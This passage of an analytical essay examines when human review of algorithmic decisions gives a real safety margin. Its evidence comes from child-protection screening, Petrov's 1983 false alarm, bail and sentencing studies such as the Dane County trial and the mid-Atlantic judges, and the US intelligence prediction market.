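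The conditions were also favourable. Workers heard the call themselves, could look up the correct family records and had time to read them. They had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who have never decided without a score, would do as well.

The workers' corrections may have helped hide the fault, because they seem to have dealt with it one case at a time without realising that the software was broken. Someone reviewing the overrides might have found the problem sooner by noticing a run of cases in which workers found more family history than the score implied.

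### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the country's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then up to four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov correctly judged the warning a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

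Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar, which works independently of the satellites, had found nothing. Even so, he said he was never sure.

His doubt made statistical sense, because even an accurate system will give mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is extremely rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights it will raise about 100 false alarms and one true one. About 99% of its alarms are therefore false, even though it is right on 99.9% of nights. But an officer who reasoned only in this way would also dismiss the real attack, so the officer needs separate evidence, such as the radar, to tell a true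 alarm from a false one.

In June 1980, American officers' displays showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the officers went back to the raw data from the warning sensors and found that no missiles had been launched. A single computer chip had failed. The raw data had not passed through that chip, so the officers could check the displays without relying on one person's intuition.

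Petrov's case is weaker evidence for a human veto than its fame suggests. People remember him because he was right, and one correct override is little evidence of how often officers in his position would be right. Some specialists also doubt that his report would have started a war, because it would have gone through at least three more levels of assessment before a launch order. He also didn't have a proper veto. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he breached his instructions by not reporting the attack. "Nobody would have said a word against it," he said of sending the report. He believed that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have sent it, in which case the Soviet Union had a safety margin only when he was on duty.

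### Rules that ask for what people cannot do

Many laws assume that a human check works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and related documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must be free to override the machine, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches.

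A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone sign the results. The freedom to override a system helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, and most of the studies Green reviews suggest they cannot. London police, for example, judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies on meaningful oversight usually call for officials to understand the system and avoid relying on it too much. But in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

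Green also finds it contradictory that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether someone else's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own. The *Loomis* ruling has a similar problem. The court upheld the sentence partly because the scores had made no difference to it, but scores can improve sentencing only if they sometimes change the sentence.

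Green thinks the greater danger is that the human check makes a bad tool look safe. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failure.

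Green's criticism of the rules is persuasive, but the contradiction is less complete than it sounds. The reviewer in the arithmetic example made more errors than the machine but still cut the expected harm by almost half, because some errors did more harm than others. In Allegheny County, workers had records and phone calls that the faulty score did not reflect, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of its errors. His argument applies most strongly when the reviewer sees only the information the machine used and gets no feedback on past overrides, which many of the laws he surveyed would allow.

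Green opposes letting algorithms decide without people. He proposes that an agency first show that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight with members of the public and then with practitioners before using the algorithm on real cases. It would also publish the evidence and need public approval to go ahead. This would be slow, and experiments with volunteers may not predict how officials behave at work, but the agency would have measured how well people oversee the algorithm instead of assuming that they can.

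### Checks that share the machine's bias

A veto gives little protection if the reviewer is inclined to make the same mistakes as the machine. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes one version of this, called selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the paper's experiments in the Netherlands, participants decided which of three teachers should lose their job. They saw numerical scores for the teachers, which came from either an algorithm or human experts, and written evaluations that pointed to a different teacher than the scores did.

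Most participants went against the score. Across two studies with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from experts, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second study, 12.3% dismissed that teacher when the name sounded Moroccan and 8.6% when it sounded Dutch. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because it only just passed a statistical test for an effect in the expected direction. Most of the difference came from people given the experts' score. Among those given the algorithm's score, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%.

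A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found the reverse. They were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%), and less likely to follow an algorithm than to follow human experts (4.8% against 8.6%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this study in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal, and they think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have wanted to give acceptable answers to a survey from a panel with government links. The experiments therefore don't establish that officials follow algorithms selectively.

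In the scandal itself, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when it selected benefit claims for closer inspection. Employees checked the selected claims by hand but still wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with a migration background, and demanded tens of thousands of euros from some of them. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination in both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations. The human check failed because the officials shared the algorithm's bias, so it gave the least protection to the families the algorithm discriminated against.

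### Human errors that nobody records

Software usually leaves a record of what it recommended, so investigators can count its errors later, but people's errors often leave no record. Grimon and Mills found that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Each decision not to investigate had probably looked reasonable at the time. Researchers saw the pattern only when they linked the old reports to what happened later.

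The same problem affects overrides. A reviewer who stops a machine error can usually point to it, but a wrong reversal may look like ordinary caution. In the arithmetic above, an agency that counted only successes would report 30 caught errors whether the reviewer had reversed 60 correct decisions or 600. With 600, the expected harm would be 800, compared with 500 from the machine alone.

If an agency measures a tool's error rate but not its staff's, leaving decisions to staff removes errors from the agency's statistics, whether or not fewer errors occur.

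### How to tell a margin from nominal control

An outsider can check most of the conditions that make a veto work without having to judge anyone's state of mind.

| Condition | Evidence of a safety margin | Evidence of nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The reviewer has sources that do not pass through the machine | The reviewer sees only the machine's output or summary |
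| Time | The reviewer can consult those sources before the decision takes effect | The number of cases or the deadline makes this impossible |
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and practises it | The reviewer has only ever approved the machine's answers |
| Real authority | A reasonable override takes effect and brings no penalty | Overrides need rare permission or damage a career |
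| Recorded overrides | The agency logs overrides and follows up their results | The agency knows only that a person signed |
| Measured human baseline | The agency knows how often people err with and without the machine | The agency has error rates only for the machine |

Independent information matters most, because the other conditions cannot make up for its absence. A skilled officer with an hour to spare and full authority will still accept a false alarm if every screen relies on the same faulty chip. The time available for review is easier to measure. If an official has to approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day, each case gets less than two and a half minutes, and an auditor can check whether that is long enough to open the underlying file.

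People lose skills they no longer use, and this can happen without anyone noticing. An agency could have its reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. This would keep them in practice and provide some of the data for a human baseline. Green also cites research in which making a preliminary decision improved the results.

Formal rules can overstate or understate people's real power to override a machine. Workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a mandatory case alone, yet they left about a third of these cases alone. Petrov's instructions gave him no right to withhold his report, but he withheld it. A better test is what happened to the last few people who overrode the machine, including those who turned out to be wrong.

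Records are useful only if they include the results of both overrides and accepted recommendations. Before June 1980, the US warning centre did not record false data from its equipment, although the equipment produced it two or three times a year. The best baseline is a control group like the one in the child protection trial, where some teams worked without the score. If that is impossible, an agency can slip test cases with known answers into the normal workload to learn how many machine errors its reviewers catch and how many correct answers they reverse. Both numbers are needed to check the condition for a useful veto.

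Test cases provide less evidence about rare disasters. If an officer catches all 30 planted errors, the officer's true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The planted errors will also resemble failures somebody has already thought of, whereas a shared system is most likely to fail everywhere in a situation nobody foresaw. Agencies can stage surprise exercises for such situations, but officers who suspect an exercise may be more willing to override the machine than in a real emergency.

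## Whether bail and sentencing tools beat judges, and whether overrides help

Bail courts are one of the few places where researchers can check how human overrides turn out. A large court decides thousands of similar cases a year, keeps the tool's recommendations on file and finds out whether the people it released returned to court. Even so, the main studies seem to contradict one another. In simulations based on New York records, an algorithm easily outperformed the judges. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, the tool alone would have set bail needlessly more often than the judge, who was free to ignore it. The results differ partly because the researchers tested very different tools.

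### Tools that add up points

Most risk assessment tools in use are far simpler than a modern AI system. The Public Safety Assessment, which Dane County used, combines nine factors, mostly about criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers seem to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The maker of COMPAS publishes little about the tool's formula, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

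A more powerful model might not be much more accurate. Machine learning does best with rich material such as text, sound or video, whereas a court database holds only a handful of facts about each defendant. Simulations comparing machine learning with older methods of predicting crime have had mixed results.

### What an AUC of 0.7 means in court

Researchers usually measure how well a tool's scores rank people by calculating its AUC. Suppose a tool scores seven released defendants on a scale from 1 to 6. Police later arrest three of them, who had scores of 5, 4 and 2. The other four had scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 12 ways to pair an arrested person with one of the others. The arrested person has the higher score in 8 pairs and the same score in 2. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 9/12, or 0.75.

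In a 2021 review by Sarah Desmarais and colleagues, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed nine sentencing tools in 2022 and found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75.

An AUC of 0.70 still leaves many errors. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would offend if released, and the tool recommends jailing the 25 with the highest scores. If the scores of those who would offend and those who would not follow bell curves of equal width, the tool identifies about 11 of the 25 who would offend and recommends jailing about 14 who would not. A random choice would identify about 6, so the tool is much better than chance. But it is wrong about 28 people, the 14 it would jail unnecessarily and the 14 it misses, whereas a court that released everyone would be wrong about 25.

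A court also needs to know whether the predicted risks are accurate, which the AUC doesn't measure because it depends only on the order of the scores. A tool that reported double everyone's true risk would have the same AUC as one that reported the risks correctly. Few studies check calibration, which would reveal the difference. Most studies also count new arrests or convictions as the outcome, and these depend on police activity as well as on who commits crimes. Missed hearings are a more reliable outcome because they don't depend on how heavily police patrol an area.

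### Why judges are hard to score on the same scale

Court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released. Because of this gap, known as the selective labels problem, the same records can fit either a careless judge or a perceptive one. Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. The judge releases 60, and 12 of them, or 20%, miss court. An analyst who applies that rate to the other 40 will conclude that jailing them prevented 8 missed hearings. But the judge may have jailed those 40 because of something in the police report that the database leaves out. If half of them would have missed court, jailing them prevented 20 missed hearings.

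Judges may also have aims that the tool ignores, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. Even the aims the law permits at a bail hearing vary by state. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Iowa tells judges to weigh both flight and new crime, while New York's law concerns only flight. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the Dane County trial, explains that Wisconsin judges may set bail only at the amount needed to bring the defendant back to court. Suppose a Wisconsin judge releases someone who attends every hearing but is arrested for theft in the meantime. The judge was right about the risk that bail is meant to address, but a study that counts new arrests will record the release as an error.

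### The New York simulations

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) avoided much of the selective labels problem. In their New York data, cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. They can simulate jailing the 10 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released.

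In simulations, letting the algorithm decide could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without putting more people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The researchers built the machine-learning model themselves, so the result shows what such a model might do but is little evidence about the point scores that courts actually use.

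Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of predicted risk, rather than jailing only the next riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, probably because it applied their usual policy more consistently.

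Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed these records while assuming less about what the judges wanted. A judge may jail few people because he dislikes jailing them, not because he misjudges the risk. Rambachan looked for decisions that such preferences could not explain, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made these mistakes improved the results. Whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighs jail against missed hearings.

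### The trial in Dane County

Unlike the New York simulations, in which an algorithm made the decisions, the Dane County trial tested what a judge does with a tool's advice. Clerks calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

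Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They couldn't count needless cash bail directly, but they could work out whether the printout changed how common it was. Because case numbers were effectively random, about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gave each of these people either a signature bond or needless cash bail, so if signature bonds were more common among them in one group, needless cash bail was less common there by the same amount.

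The counts in Imai and colleagues show how small the change was.

| Share of cases | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |

With the printout, needless cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points less common and mistaken signature bonds about 1.1 points less common. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

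They also estimated how the tool would have done alone. Because it never decided a case, they could only calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The tool would have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge. It is less clear whether it would have made more errors in total, since that difference was significant only for non-white defendants. The judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At the lower ratios they tried, the data do not settle which was better.

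Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial, so the finding may not apply to judges in general. Ben-Michael and colleagues sometimes write "judges", but they describe the same judge deciding with and without the recommendation. The trial's final report refers to "Commissioners", the county's title for the officials who hold first hearings, so other commissioners may have heard some of the later cases.

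Raji and Liu also warn that a judge who sees the score in only half of all cases may ignore it for the sake of consistency, or may learn which factors affect it and apply that knowledge to cases where the score isn't shown. Either reaction would make the two groups more alike, so the trial would understate the effect of showing the score in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit such spillovers by using only each person's first arrest in the study.

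*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results from all 30 months of the trial. The printout moved decisions towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all cases with the printout led to a new crime, compared with 27% without it. Missed hearings and days in jail did not change significantly either.

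Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The tool sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The type of bail also seems to have affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented little.

Evidence from other courts is weaker but points the same way. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found small falls in jailing and reoffending where courts used risk assessment tools, but they judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

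### Which advice judges reject

The Dane County judge overrode recommendations for cash bail more often than recommendations for a signature bond. The judge set cash bail in 243 of the 948 cases with a printout, while the override counts imply that the tool recommended cash bail in 335 cases and a signature bond in 613. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) reports much the same pattern in a large mid-Atlantic city.

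| | Lenient advice the judge rejected | Harsh advice the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County (signature bond or cash bail) | 11% | 48% |
| Mid-Atlantic city (release or detention) | 12% | 54% |

Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other courts, including work by Shamena Anwar, Shawn Bushway and John Engberg. Frequent overrides therefore seem normal, and judges are most likely to reject advice to be harsh.

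The blame account predicts the opposite pattern, but fear of blame still seems to matter when public attention is high. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have prevented little of it.

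### Whether the overrides were right

Judges may reject a tool's advice because they are stricter or more lenient overall, or because they rank defendants' risk differently. Only the ranking shows who predicts better, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 83 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

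effect of the judge's discretion = (misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share)

Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested again before trial. A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the tool would have.

Some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random. For any score, some judges release nearly everyone at or below it and others release fewer. The researchers plotted defendants' misconduct against judges' release rates and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone at or below that score. Many judges were already close to that point, so the estimate required little extrapolation.

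The 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. The judges released 83% of defendants, so that is roughly 750 more people who missed court or were arrested again.

Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% did worse than the tool, and the other 10% beat it. In the published version, Angelova and colleagues report that the judges who beat the tool also made fairer overrides.

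The better judges overrode the tool about as often as their colleagues did for defendants with similar records, and they were no more lenient. Their politics and experience were also similar, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency that limited overrides to improve its decisions would restrict good and bad judges alike.

The two groups mainly differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which had little predictive value, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a report of a threat to a witness. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges preferred conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. After another defendant was arrested for a violent crime, the weaker judges were also much more likely to detain low-risk people, but this did not measurably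 reduce misconduct.

In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to look for, but they did not test whether this training works.

A court that wanted to let only the best 10% of judges override the tool would first have to identify them. Each judge had about 610 cases on average, and the estimates for individual judges were mostly too uncertain to show which judges were good. The estimated share of better judges is more reliable because it draws on all the cases together.

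The results also depend on knowing what judges are supposed to achieve. By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be for sentencing. Some judges might still care more about violent crime than missed hearings, but the results were similar when the researchers looked at violent crime alone or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

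### Why the results differ

| | New York | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Machine-learning model built by researchers | Nine-factor score designed for use anywhere in the US | Point score developed for the city |
| **People deciding** | Many judges | One judge in the interim data | 62 judges |
| **Release rates** | Equal for judge and algorithm | Tool harsher than the judge | Equal for judge and tool |
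| **Result** | Algorithm better | Judge set less needless bail | Tool better than about 90% of judges |

Much of the tool's poor performance in Dane County may come from its cutoff for recommending cash bail. It recommended cash bail in 35% of the cases with a printout, while the judge set it in 26%. A harsher rule will usually produce more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants as well as the judge does. The county could have chosen a more lenient cutoff without changing the scores. Imai and colleagues suggest that the recommendations were too severe unless one gives enough weight to preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

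A tool's complexity probably matters less than it seems. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simple score predicted misconduct almost as well as a machine-learning model like the one in the New York study. However, the simple score was developed on local defendants, unlike the Dane County tool.

The judges also had different amounts of information. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer attended every first hearing in Dane County. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and a prosecutor almost never attended. The city's judges therefore had fewer chances to learn something that the tool did not use. No study has varied how much information judges get while keeping the tool the same, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

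The Wisconsin results don't contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a tool, because they come from one Dane County judge, who may have belonged to a skilled minority like the one in the mid-Atlantic city. The interim sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the advice. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a change from 16% to 18.4% requires about 3,900 released people in each group, and the interim data had 705 people with signature bonds in each.

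### Sentencing and the leniency shown to young defendants

Sentencing judges have more aims than bail judges. They may want to punish, deter or rehabilitate, and *State v. Loomis* bars Wisconsin judges from letting a risk score decide a sentence. It is therefore harder to call an override at sentencing a mistake.

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool but often departed from its advice, particularly by giving lenient sentences to young defendants it rated as high risk.

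This leniency may not have been an error. Young people tend to have high scores because they reoffend more often, but many judges also consider them less responsible for their actions, which is a reason for a shorter sentence. If a judge overrides the advice for that reason, a study that counted only reoffending would wrongly treat the override as a prediction error.

The explanation is less convincing if judges don't realise how much risk they are accepting. A court could check by showing them reoffending rates by age and asking what sentence they would give. Judges who became harsher had probably underestimated the risk, while those who kept the same sentences were probably pursuing a different aim.

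Other overrides are much harder to defend because they treat Black defendants more harshly, which no accepted aim of sentencing justifies. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac also found that Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice would suggest. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* similarly reports that when the tool recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges disproportionately refused it to Black defendants, whose jail terms were about a month longer on average than those of similar White defendants.

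Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool's advice on whom to keep out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature wanted roughly this tradeoff. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for imprisoning them, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimated.

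The tool's influence in Virginia faded over time, which is some evidence against the fear that judges will rely on a tool more as they get used to it. They may have found the scores unhelpful, or gone back to old habits when the novelty wore off. The decline also means that a trial in a tool's first year could overstate its lasting effect.

### Language models compared with judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, choose between cash bail and release in the Dane County cases, using the same facts as the Public Safety Assessment. Llama 3 set needless cash bail considerably more often than the judge did, but the two generally did not differ significantly in how often they released someone who went on to commit a new crime.

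Current models are much stronger than Llama 3, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do. Llama 3 also had no access to the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, which the judge could use and which are the kind of material language models handle best. A newer model given only the same few facts might not do much better, because those facts have limited predictive value. A model that read the whole file would be a fairer comparison, but it might also be swayed by irrelevant details, as the weaker judges were.

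Other experiments compare how models and judges apply the law. In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. Some people would call the model the better judge and others would fault it for ignoring sympathy, and no later event could show who was right. Bail is a better test because researchers can check whether a released defendant returned to court.

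Courts can run such a test without letting a model decide any cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works for any system whose decisions researchers can compute for old cases. A county that has data from a randomised trial could therefore test each new model on the same defendants' records.

### Data that would settle whether a court's overrides help

A court can learn a good deal from its lenient overrides because it can observe what people do after release. In Dane County, the judge gave signature bonds to 162 people against the tool's advice. The court can count how many of them stayed out of trouble and compare that share with the share at which a veto breaks even. Whether the overrides helped depends on *c*, so the court should choose *c* before it looks at the results.

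Harsh overrides are harder to evaluate because the court cannot tell from ordinary records whether the 70 people who got cash bail against the tool's advice would have behaved well on signature bonds. The court could release some such defendants by lottery, limited to minor charges where the law allows either choice. If a lottery is unacceptable to the court, it can assign cases to judges at random and compare strict judges with lenient ones, as Angelova and colleagues did.

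The court also needs to know what the judge would have done without the tool. The Dane County judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in about 30% of cases without the printout and just under 25% with it. Most of these disagreements would therefore have occurred without the printout, and the advice changed few decisions. If judges recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score, the court could tell which decisions the score changed, and whether for better or worse.

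Judges should also record why they disagree with the tool. They could mark on a short form whether they think the risk estimate is wrong or accept it but have another reason for their decision. The court could then check disputed estimates against outcomes and leave disagreements about aims to legislators or higher courts. Judges may not always know or admit their reasons, so the form would supplement the outcome data.

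A new trial should randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see every score and others see none. This would answer Raji and Liu's objection that seeing scores in only some cases changes how a judge uses them. Small counties would need to pool their results, because a trial with only a few judges can't separate the tool's effect from the habits of the judges who happened to receive it.

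## Whether intelligence agencies reject better forecasts, and why

Intelligence agencies often forecast coups, sanctions and wars in wording too vague to score afterwards, whereas a bail court learns within months whether a released defendant came back. Between 2010 and 2020, however, the US agencies also ran a scored forecasting system on their classified network. Its forecasts seem to have been more accurate than those in the agencies' written reports, although one critic has seriously challenged the main comparison. Analysts hardly ever cited the system's forecasts.

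### What an analyst has to deliver

An intelligence report contains a judgment about what is happening or will happen, the evidence for it, and how sure the analysts are. The US rules for such reports grew out of two failures: the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress demanded better standards in 2004, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in a directive called *ICD 203*. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

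Accuracy is only one of the nine "tradecraft" standards for intelligence analysts. According to *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), analysts must also describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, consider alternative explanations, and explain any change from earlier judgments.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a coup at 70%, and its past forecasts have been more accurate than the analysts'. The number alone meets few of these standards. It covers uncertainty only in part, because agencies distinguish how likely an event is from how much confidence the evidence supports. An analyst may think a coup 70% likely but have low confidence in that figure because it depends on one doubtful informant. A research note from the National Intelligence University quotes the 2007 directive, which required agencies to state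 their confidence and "explain the basis for ascribing it". A model's track record could provide part of that basis, but somebody would have to compile it.

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance team that reports a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. An AI tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" mixes interpretation with fact. To meet the standards, the tool would have to list what the team saw, cite a source for the claim that such driving suggests an attempt to shake off surveillance, and offer another plausible explanation.

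McMahon also wants the directive to say that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment", which would make responsibility retention a job requirement. Taken literally, this would stop an analyst from adopting a forecast solely on the basis of its source's better record. The existing standards are less strict and would let an analyst cite the 70% figure alongside other sources, describe the track record behind it and explain any disagreement with it. The directive also tells analysts to use all available sources, so leaving out an accurate forecast is arguably a breach too.

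### The prediction market

The scored system was a prediction market, in which people trade shares in possible events. If a share pays 1 point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and it trades at 0.60, the market's forecast is about 60%. The market pools human opinions and involves no AI, but analysts still had to choose, much as they would with an AI, between their own judgment and an unexplained number with a good record.

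*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the history of the intelligence agencies' prediction market. ODNI and IARPA, the agencies' research arm, launched the market in 2010, and about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited it over its lifetime. Funding ran out in 2020.

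IARPA also paid for a public forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers for probabilities directly and gave more weight to those with the best records. The team's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

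The main evidence that the market beat the agencies' reports comes from Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018). They posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports as questions on the market. Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, five experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probability each forecast implied. The error was the distance between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.3 if the event occurs and 0.7 if it doesn't.

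The market's average error was 0.302 and the reports' was 0.416. Traders' newer information seems to explain little of this gap, even though at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the market question. Newer information should have helped more as the delay grew, but the market's lead was largest after short delays and almost vanished after delays of more than 50 days. When the readers made a second estimate that took recent events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

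Neither the reports nor the market forecasts were well calibrated. When readers took a report to mean that an event was 60–80% likely, the event happened a third of the time. When a market forecast was in that range, the event happened 27% of the time.

### Whether the reports or their wording were at fault

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and doubted that the market had beaten the analysts. The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report. Mandel compared all of these using squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily.

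| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after the report | 0.150 |

Before they saw the report, readers working alone did about as well as the market. Afterwards they did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel also found that readers' estimates of what a report implied tended to follow their own opinions. The figure of 0.252 may therefore reflect the difficulty of turning prose into a number more than any ignorance among the reports' authors.

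This criticism is strong, but the reports are still a poor way to tell policymakers what to expect. For 83 of the questions, at least two people estimated what the report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. If experienced analysts disagree that much about what a report means, a busy minister is unlikely to read it correctly.

The reports' analysis was still useful. In 37 cases a reader moved away from a report's forecast after reading it, and in 32 of those the reader's own forecast improved. The agencies may therefore have had less to gain from the market than its supporters thought, and might have gained as much by asking their analysts for numbers.

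### Why hardly anyone used it

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the forecasting programmes, and grouped their answers under five obstacles. An interviewee could mention several.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
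| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

"Bureaucratic politics" often meant that using the forecasts was nobody's job, so they went unused without anyone having to reject them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most senior reports, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research mission.

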